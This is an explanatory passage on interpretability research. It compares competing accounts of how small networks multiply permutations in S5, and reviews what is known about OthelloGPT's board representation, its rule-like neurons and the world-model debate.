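Modular addition is one case of a more general task, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 permutations of five objects form another, called S5, whose task truth is a table of 14,400 products.

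Three teams have analysed small networks trained on this table. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that neurons in the same kind of network sort permutations into equal-sized sets called cosets. Wu and colleagues then found that both descriptions fit the individual neurons but that neither explains how the neurons work together. Their own explanation does so for about half of the networks they trained.

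### Permutations and cosets

A permutation rearranges objects 1 to 5 among places 1 to 5, and the product *xy* is the result of applying *y* first and then *x*. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Stander and colleagues give an example with four objects, in which one permutation reverses the row and another swaps the objects in the first and third places. Swapping and then reversing turns 1234 into 4123, but reversing and then swapping gives 2341.

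A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup of S5, because applying two of them in a row also leaves object 5 in place. This subgroup divides S5 into five sets of 24 permutations, called cosets, according to where each permutation moves object 5. Because the order of multiplication matters, the subgroup also divides S5 in a second way, according to which object each permutation moves to place 5.

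The 60 even permutations, those made of an even number of swaps, form another subgroup. Its two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. The product of two odd permutations is even, and the product of an odd and an even permutation is odd.

### Permutations as matrices

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. The sign representation of S5 uses single numbers, 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones.

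For three objects, we get a more informative representation by placing them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every permutation of the corners is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. For five objects, we need five points that are all the same distance apart, which requires four dimensions, so each permutation becomes a 4 × 4 matrix. These matrices form the standard representation of S5.

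Both are irreducible, meaning they can't be split into smaller representations. The 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones that shuffle a list of five numbers are not irreducible, because shuffling never changes a list of five equal numbers. Removing the direction along which all five numbers are equal leaves the standard representation. S5 has seven irreducible representations, including a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. In modular addition, the irreducible representations are rotations of a circle, and each one corresponds to a frequency.

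### The representation explanation

Chughtai and colleagues propose that a network combines *x* and *y* in three steps, with ρ(*x*) standing for the matrix that a representation assigns to *x*:

1. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(*xy*).
3. For every candidate answer *z*, the output weights compute the trace of ρ(*xy*)ρ(*z*⁻¹), where *z*⁻¹ is the inverse of *z* and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

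The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when *z* is the right answer. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that *xy* and *z* send to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and a wrong answer that is one swap away scores 2. A network can widen this gap by adding the sign representation, because an answer one swap away has the opposite sign. If both traces have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.

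For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is twice the clock's logit, so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

The team's main network has no attention. It looks up a separate embedding for each input and passes the embeddings to 128 ReLU neurons. The team trained it on 40% of the table, and it grokked. The traces of the standard and sign representations explain 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and using only these two components lowers the loss by 70%. The same two representations account for more than 99.9% of the embeddings. Of the 128 neurons, 119 use the standard representation, seven use the sign representation and two are never active.

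The evidence for the multiplication step is less direct. Only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons' activity corresponds to ρ(*xy*), while most of the rest depends on *x* or *y* alone. But the answers depend on that small part. Removing it raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the other parts made no difference. Weighted sums over the neurons also reconstructed the matrices of ρ(*xy*) almost exactly.

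This shows that the neurons' output contains the product, but not how ReLU produces it. Chughtai and colleagues worked this out only for the sign representation. If *s* and *t* are the signs of the two inputs, four neurons are enough:

ReLU(*s* + *t*) + ReLU(−*s* − *t*) − ReLU(*s* − *t*) − ReLU(*t* − *s*) = 2*st*

They expected the 4 × 4 matrices to work similarly, and gave a formula for multiplying entries that are all 0, 1 or −1. That formula subtracts a constant before applying ReLU, but the layer in their main network has no bias term to supply the constant, so the central step of the algorithm remained unexplained.

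The first and last steps have more support. The team trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, including modular addition, and found the same pattern. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that a version of this pattern also explains much of what a transformer does in modular multiplication, where some numbers have no inverse.

### The coset explanation

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the permutations of six objects. Each neuron adds a number that depends only on *x* to one that depends only on *y*, then applies ReLU. The team noticed that these numbers took only a few values, and that all the permutations in a coset shared a value.

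The table shows their example of a neuron that detects whether object 5 ends up in place 1.

| Place | Value if *x* moves the object in this place to place 1 | Value if *y* moves object 5 to this place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose *y* moves object 5 to place 2. If *x* then moves the object in place 2 to place 1, object 5 ends up in place 1, and the two values cancel (2 − 2 = 0). If *x* instead leaves the object in place 1 where it is, a different object ends up there, and the sum is 4 − 2 = 2. The sum is zero only when the product puts object 5 in place 1.

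An active neuron therefore means that object 5 is not in place 1, and the output weights lower the logits of all answers that put it there. An inactive neuron is ambiguous, because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so other neurons have to supply the missing information. Neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place together rule out every wrong answer, since any wrong answer puts at least two objects in the wrong place.

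To see how common these neurons are, the team compared each neuron's variance within the cosets of every subgroup with its overall variance. More than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant within those cosets. This pattern formed as the networks began to generalise.

Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. This is weak evidence, because only about one neuron per network failed. A stricter cut-off is more informative, because it removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and accuracy still stayed at 100% in at least three-quarters of the networks.

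### Where the two explanations conflicted

Stander and colleagues argue that coset neurons can produce the logits that Chughtai and colleagues took as evidence for matrix multiplication. In the standard representation, the trace depends only on how many objects *xy* and *z* send to the same place. A network that counts shared cosets would produce the same logits without using matrices.

They also looked for the matrices themselves and found only the sign representation. This disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as finding a matrix. Chughtai and colleagues reconstructed the standard matrices by combining many neurons. This shows that the information is available, but not that the network uses each matrix as a unit.

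The representation account also doesn't explain why neurons would be constant on cosets. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the two don't correspond one to one. Output weights had an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons that detected the same coset, but the correlation was close to zero between neurons that detected different cosets of related subgroups.

The coset explanation also had a gap. Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron used only one irreducible representation, when most functions that are constant on cosets mix several. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied another group in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, cite the dispute as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a model has learned.

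### A set of vectors that the group rearranges

Wu and colleagues found that the weights contain a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only swap with one another. They call such a set a ρ-set. The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for the permutations of three objects, and the five evenly spaced points are one for the standard representation of S5. In networks trained on two other groups, the vectors formed the corners of a tetrahedron and an icosahedron.

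Each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors from the set, *u* and *v*, which can be the same vector. All the neurons in a circuit also share one fixed vector, *d*. With a dot for the dot product, the neuron's value before ReLU and its output weight for the answer *z* are:

value before ReLU = *u* · ρ(*x*)*d* − *d* · ρ(*y*)*v*

output weight = −*u* · ρ(*z*)*v*

Multiplying the output weight by the neuron's activity and adding up all the pairs gives the circuit's contribution to the logit of *z*:

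−Σ (*u* · ρ(*z*)*v*) × ReLU(*u* · ρ(*x*)*d* − *d* · ρ(*y*)*v*)

Stander and colleagues' example neuron fits this formula exactly. If the dot products of *d* with the five vectors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron for the first and fifth vectors has the values in the table above. With the vectors scaled suitably, its output weight is −0.8 for answers that put object 5 in place 1 and 0.2 for all other answers.

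With these numbers, the sum of all 25 neurons gives the right answer a logit of 8 for each of the 14,400 input pairs, and gives wrong answers logits between −4 and 6. Each neuron compares two numbers and doesn't have to multiply matrices. The right product can be distinguished from the others only after the output weights add the neurons together.

The right answer gets the same logit every time because changing *x* or *y* only changes which neuron has which activity. Relabelling the vectors to undo this gives:

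−Σ (*u* · ρ(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)*v*) × ReLU(*d* · (*u* − *v*))

For the right answer, *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹ is the identity, so the first factor is *u* · *v*. This factor is largest when *u* and *v* are the same vector, but the ReLU is then zero, so the minus sign doesn't turn these large products into penalties. Wu and colleagues prove that, for the standard representation and any *d*, no wrong answer can score higher than the right one.

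### How one property covers both earlier observations

A neuron's weights in this circuit are constant on cosets because many permutations move a given vector to the same position. In the standard representation, the 24 permutations that send object 5 to place 2 all send the fifth vector to the second, so they give the same dot product with *d*. The weights also involve only one representation, because they are linear combinations of the entries of that representation's matrices.

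Neither observation implies the other. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 stay within the standard representation because they sum to zero. Adding 1 to each would keep them constant on the same cosets but mix in the trivial representation. Conversely, the trace of the standard representation uses only that representation, but it can't be constant on cosets because it reaches its maximum of 4 only at the identity.

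Wu and colleagues prove that weights must come from a ρ-set if they are constant on cosets and use only one irreducible representation. Weights that are constant on cosets can be written as a list with one number per coset, and the group acts on this list by permuting the cosets. This action splits into irreducible representations. If the weights use only one of them, projecting the cosets into that representation gives the ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the group permutes.

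For a single neuron's input weights, then, the ρ-set adds nothing to the two earlier observations combined. The new findings are that the output weights depend on the same two vectors as the input weights, that all the neurons in a circuit share *d*, and that every pair of vectors is present with the same total strength.

Later theory supports part of this account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation and lines up its input and output weights much as Wu and colleagues observed. This offers a reason for the pattern that Stander and colleagues could not explain, but in a simplified setting, where neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU and training uses the whole multiplication table. The theorem describes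 neurons individually, and it doesn't prove anything about a finite set of vectors or about cosets.

### Why some representations are more common

The group alone determines the possible representations, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) constructs the spaces they occupy from the multiplication table before training. The representations a network uses vary from run to run. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in their random starting points, and expected representations with smaller matrices to be more common.

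Multiplying each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation gives another representation with 4 × 4 matrices. This sign-twisted version separates right answers from wrong ones better. The right answer scores 4 in both versions, but the best wrong answer scores only 1 in the sign-twisted version, compared with 2 in the standard one. The researchers were puzzled that networks nevertheless learned the sign-twisted version less often.

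Wu and colleagues explain the difference by the number of neurons each representation needs. In the sign-twisted version, odd permutations also reverse the vectors, so the ρ-set must contain the five vectors and their opposites. A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set, so it needs 10 × 10 = 100 neurons instead of 5 × 5 = 25.

| Representation | Matrix size | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for all pairs | How often networks learned it |
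|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 2 | 4 | Most often |
| Standard | 4 × 4 | 5 | 25 | Most often |
| First five-dimensional | 5 × 5 | 6 | 36 | Less often |
| Sign-twisted standard | 4 × 4 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 × 5 | 12 | 144 | Less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 × 6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

(With an output bias, networks can implement the sign with only two neurons.)

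Wu and colleagues report that ranking the representations by the size of the ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by frequency, but the fit is looser than that suggests. Chughtai and colleagues describe the three representations in the middle as about equally common, although the number of neurons they need ranges from 36 to 144. Their networks had only 128 neurons, so one that learned the second five-dimensional representation could not have had a neuron for every pair. The explanation accounts well for the preference for the standard representation, but it can't fully account for how often networks learn the larger ones.

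### Interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by altering their networks. If the explanation is right, for example, reversing the sign of both inputs' values should do no harm, because values that cancelled before will still cancel, while reversing the sign of only one input's values should ruin the network's performance. The results matched their predictions.

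Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity, so the networks can't use cosets in the way the explanation requires.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
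| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both groups, so the S5 results provide little evidence for cosets. The networks that add modulo 53 started with a higher loss because the team trained them for less time, which may be why noise harmed them more.

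Stander and colleagues found it especially informative that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, because they saw no reason to expect this from the representation algorithm. Wu and colleagues explain the drop more generally. They split ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, as Yip and colleagues did, and in their circuit the linear contributions cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore just doubles the logits. In the 25-neuron example, the right answer's logit rises from 8 to 16 and the best wrong answer's from 6 to 12. This wider gap lowers the loss, as it would for any network that already answers correctly.

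### Testing the explanations with proofs

Wu and colleagues then turned both the coset explanation and their own explanation into compact proofs, and tested them on 100 networks trained on S5, each with 128 neurons.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| ρ-set explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
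| ρ-set explanation, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | Not reported separately |

The ρ-set proof saves time because the idealised network scores the right answer above the best wrong one by the same margin for all 14,400 input pairs, so running the network once is enough to find that margin.

The coset proof failed because it had to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation doesn't specify. The explanation requires values that cancel for the right pairs of cosets, but many sets of values do that, and some would make a poor network. It also requires the output weights to be lower for answers in the coset, but doesn't constrain them further. Stander and colleagues had not discussed the output bias, so the team also tried networks without one, but the guarantee was still useless.

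Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some worst-case assumptions in their coset proof may have been stronger than necessary. The ρ-set proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. In the 55 networks that fit the explanation, replacing all the weights with idealised versions also lowered the loss.

### Networks that the new explanation does not fit

The guarantees were mostly either close to 100% or zero. Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor guarantees and found that many departed from the ρ-set circuit in one of two ways:

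- **The neurons don't share one vector *d*.** Changing the inputs then does more than move activity from one neuron to another, so one run of the idealised network no longer covers every input pair. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on an inferior solution.
- **Some pairs of vectors have no neuron.** The sum in the formula is then incomplete. The team suspects that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the neurons in a pizza network approximate an integral, but did not confirm this.

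The team identified these departures by studying failures, so the 91.7% average describes how well the proof works when the explanation holds and is not an independent estimate of how often the explanation is right. The averages also imply that the other 45 networks had guarantees of almost exactly zero, even though they answered correctly.

The explanation failed more often for other groups. It did not fit 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects or 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. Missing pairs were more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. Doubling the number of neurons to 256 made no significant difference for the even permutations, so a shortage of neurons is probably not the main cause.

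All of the S5 networks, including the 45 that the new explanation doesn't fit, matched both earlier observations. A researcher could correctly identify the representation and the cosets for every neuron in one of those 45 and still not know how the network multiplies permutations. Before using an S5 network as ground truth for a complete mechanism, evaluators would need to check that its neurons share *d* and cover every pair.

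## How much is known about a network trained to play legal Othello moves?

Researchers have established that OthelloGPT, a network with about 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, represents the state of every square on the board. They know part of how it computes and uses this information, but nobody has a complete explanation of the network. By comparison, the networks that multiply permutations have only 128 neurons, and researchers can explain about half of them completely.

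Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square where it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. Because one move can change discs on the far side of the board, a list of past moves shows which squares are occupied but not who owns them.

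### Training on lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained OthelloGPT only on lists of moves such as "E3, F5, C6", where the letter is the row and the number is the column. Each of the 60 playable squares is an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that C4 is next to C5, or that there is a board at all. The network is a transformer with eight layers, usually numbered 0 to 7, and a residual stream of 512 numbers.

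The team trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The network's top-ranked move is illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the team trained a third version without games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. Most later work uses the version trained on random games.

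Judging the network only by its most likely move makes it seem slightly better than it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves and averaged the total over 1,000 games. This average rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the network's best layer. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time, so the probes were not working out the board from the moves by themselves.

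The team then tested whether the network uses this information. They picked a square, adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output indicated a different state for that square, and let the network finish its prediction. They compared the legal moves on the changed board with the same number of the network's most likely moves, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These positions could not have appeared in training, so the network was not recalling the right moves from similar games.

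Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and this has held up well. They also concluded that the representation is inherently nonlinear, but that conclusion depended on how they had labelled the squares.

### How the choice of labels hid a simpler representation

Nanda, who also led the study of modular addition, described the problem in a blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He noticed that some individual neurons fired on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd moves, and the opposite colours on even moves. (The post numbers the columns from 0.) This makes sense if the neuron responds to whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to each.

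Suppose the network's activity along one direction is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 when it belongs to the opponent ("yours").

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

Over a whole game, black and white discs each produce +1 about half the time, so a linear probe for "black" gets no usable signal from this direction. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the value with whose turn it is. The blog post suggests that the original probes had learned to do this.

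The linear probes' poor scores fit this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, and whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that identified all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be correct on about 76% of squares. The linear probe for colours in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) peaked at 75.0%.

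| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Editing became simpler too. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activity at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the original method's 0.12. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the original method.

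Li and colleagues' measurements were correct, but a failed probe only rules out the variables it was trained to read. Disc colour is the obvious variable to a person looking at a board, and the team had no reason to doubt it until someone examined the neurons. Nanda and colleagues warn that analysts can project their own preconceptions onto a network in this way. They also point out that "linear" depends on the chosen variable. For example, a neuron whose value is the square of a distance represents the squared distance linearly but the distance itself nonlinearly.

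### Other networks and a more structured description

The result also holds in separately trained networks. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own networks with one to eight layers. In the eight-layer network, a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 99.5% accurate in the last three. First-layer accuracy was similar in smaller networks, including those with one layer. The smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time.

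However, Hazineh and colleagues found no sign that the one-layer network used the board. They took two possible next moves from the same position and edited the network's activity after one move to encode the board produced by the other. The edit made the predictions similar to those for the other move in a network with four layers and one head per layer, but not in the one-layer network. The description suggests that the edit came after the one-layer network's only layer, when only the final matrix that produces the logits remained. If so, no later layer could have used the edited board, and the failed edit is weak evidence about how the layer itself works. Edits also failed in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, where the probes were near their most accurate, probably because the network had finished using the board by then.

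In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games with different rules. One variant has the same starting position and the same test for a legal move as ordinary Othello, but only the two outermost discs in a captured line change colour, so the games soon diverge. In another, captured discs disappear. Probes trained on ordinary Othello worked almost as well for editing the network's board representation in these variants as probes trained on the variants themselves. A third variant keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the symbols for the squares. Its probe directions were unrelated to those for ordinary Othello (a similarity of 0.03), but matched them almost perfectly after a rotation (0.98, against 0.68 for random directions). The same kind of board representation can therefore serve several sets of rules, so finding it doesn't establish which rules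 a network applies.

There is also more than one way to describe the representation. A standard probe has 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) instead trained a probe with one vector per square, one vector per label and a shared rule for combining them. The square vectors partly reproduced the layout of the board, with rows and columns in order. The probe was 99% accurate, and edits based on it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

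Lee and colleagues note that their probe needs only 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the standard one. Most of this saving is possible regardless of the board's structure, because choosing among three labels takes only two directions per square, which would reduce a standard probe to 65,536 parameters. The vectors for the 64 squares still need 52 dimensions, so the squares share some structure but remain largely separate. Both probes locate the same information and support successful edits, so the choice between them depends partly on what an analyst wants to explain.

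### How the network works out the board

The network finds the occupied squares first, and this is the best-understood step. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied once its symbol appears in the list. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention heads in layer 0 copy the earlier moves to the current position and write almost the opposite of each square's "empty" direction, with an average similarity of −0.862. A probe separated empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% immediately after them.

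The network has to determine who placed a disc before it can compute who owns it. Many attention heads attend only to every other move, which separates the two players' moves. In Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer network, nearly all the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to one player's moves.

Captures are harder to explain. A person would replay the game, updating the board after each move, but that takes up to 60 steps in sequence and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. By layer 5, a linear probe identified these discs with an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 97 out of 100. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc changed the predicted moves roughly as expected, leaving an average of 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the edit. This shows that the network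 uses the information, but not how it works out which discs have flipped.

The network seems to work partly by applying a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from 2024 work. Neuron 421 in layer 1 fires when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

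This rule is often right, but it doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 or whether there is a disc on D4. Suppose D4 is empty and A4 was legal because it captured discs along a different line. B4 and C4 don't change, but the neuron still pushes both towards "yours", and other parts of the network have to correct it. On this view, the network updates the board by adding up many individually unreliable rules, which researchers call a bag of heuristics, rather than by following a single procedure.

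The evidence for this view is incomplete, because a few examples can't rule out a more systematic method elsewhere in the network. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis that found circuits that pass on changes of ownership from move to move without using rules of this kind. Many separate rules don't necessarily mean the method is crude, either. An ordinary program reuses the same few lines of code for every square, but a network that checks all the squares at once may need a separate copy of the check for each one.

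### How the board becomes a list of legal moves

Once the network represents the board, a single neuron can check whether one particular line makes a move legal. Neuron 1393 from the blog post is an example. In terms of "mine" and "yours", its input weights appear to look for an empty C0, an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2. These three squares form a diagonal:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
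|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | empty | | |
| **D** | | yours | |
| **E** | | | mine |

If C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds one of the player's own, then C0 is a legal move because a disc there would trap the one on D1. An idealised neuron could detect this pattern by adding 1 for each of the three conditions that holds, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU. It would output 1 if all three hold and 0 otherwise. A linear representation of the board makes this easy, because each condition is then a weighted sum of the network's activations.

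If E2 holds another of the opponent's discs and F3 holds one of the player's own, C0 is still legal, but this neuron does not activate and a different one must. Sixteen such patterns can make C0 legal, and there are 960 across the 60 playable squares. Each layer has 2,048 neurons, more than enough to have a separate one for each pattern.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. They limited each tree to four questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The other neurons may follow longer rules, work in groups or do something that isn't rule-like. A rule for capturing three discs in a row, for example, involves five squares, too many for four questions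 to cover.

To test the rules, the team replaced the well-explained neurons in several layers with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons instead sharply reduced its accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

In the second, more specific test, the team chose two patterns for each playable square that would make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. The results were weaker near the centre of the board, so the team also reported averages without the 12 squares next to the four starting discs.

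| Effect on the square's probability | All 60 squares: matching pattern | All 60 squares: other pattern | 48 outer squares: matching pattern | 48 outer squares: other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

Switching off the neurons does more damage when their pattern is the one that makes the move legal, which supports the rules. The abstract describes the damage as roughly five to ten times greater, but only the strictest measures for the 48 outer squares show a difference that large. For all 60 squares, the damage is about two to four times greater. Even for the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the network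 must have other ways of recognising these moves.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of this. They recorded the first layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly and the first layer at which the network's predicted moves were all correct. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, increasingly often as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required the probe to be correct on only 90% of the board, or only on the squares that mattered for the legal moves. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal, so the network could often get the answer without checking every line. Edits to late positions still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network also uses the board at this stage, and the two methods seem to operate side by side.

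### The dispute over "world models"

People often cite OthelloGPT as evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can build a world model. Much of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues use it for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. OthelloGPT meets this definition, since probes can reconstruct nearly the whole board. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually means something that predicts how the world will change after an action, and a probe for the current board doesn't test that ability.

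Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, define a world model as a mapping of a world that ideally preserves its structure. They trained seven language models on Othello games: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for the next move and between 2.8% and 6.2% for producing two moves in a row.

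To avoid relying on probes, Yuan and Søgaard then measured how closely one model's activity matched another's after a linear mapping. For the random games, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided. But two models could develop similar activity because they saw similar lists of moves, even if neither represents the board. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and their most likely move was still illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so what they had in common was not enough to follow the rules reliably.

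In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judge networks by their behaviour instead. They show that predicting legal moves can be a very weak test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

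Their own tests compare what a network allows after different lists of moves. In Othello, the following two lists lead to the same board:

- E3, F5, C6, C5, D6
- E3, F5, D6, C5, C6

The compression test uses two move lists that lead to the same board. A network that tracks the board should allow exactly the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two lists that lead to different boards and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal on one but not the other. These continuations may be several moves long, since two different boards can have the same legal moves now and different ones later.

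The results depend on the training data. According to a summary by Cao and colleagues, the network trained on championship games sometimes accepts a move after one sequence of moves but rejects it after another that leads to the same board, while the network trained on random games does not. The championship network also produces mostly illegal games when a small fraction of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. Any claim that "OthelloGPT" has or lacks a world model should therefore specify the network.

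Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested what a network carries over to new tasks, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and examined its answers for other move lists. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the network's learning is organised around the board, lists that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The Othello networks instead tended to group positions by their legal next moves, so two different boards with the same legal moves got similar answers.

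The editing experiments show that the network uses individual squares to predict legal moves, while the later test shows which information it relies on when it learns something else, so the two results are compatible. Training rewarded the network only for predicting legal moves, which put little pressure on it to make other differences between boards easy to use. The later result does, however, count against the broader claim that the network has a general-purpose model of Othello that it can apply to any question about the game.

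### What Othello offers as an answer key

The best-supported finding about the network trained on random games is that its middle and later layers represent each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Several teams have read this representation with probes and changed the network's moves by editing it. Singh and colleagues also checked whether the network contains a second copy. They removed the directions that their probe used after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they treat as random guessing among three labels. This is good evidence against a second linear copy at that point in the network, but the test could not have detected a nonlinear one.

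Evaluators can therefore use these squares to score tools that look for meaningful features, provided they don't penalise a tool that, like Lee and colleagues' probe, describes the same information differently. The rules for individual neurons need more caution. Singh and colleagues offer them as ground truth for testing other methods, but a rule that explains 70% of a neuron's variance leaves 30% unexplained, and the rules explain less than 70% for more than half the neurons in layer 5. If a tool finds a different role for one of these neurons, the tool may be wrong or the rule may be incomplete. There is not yet any ground truth for how the network works out which discs have changed hands.

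## Can the learned mechanism be predicted before training?

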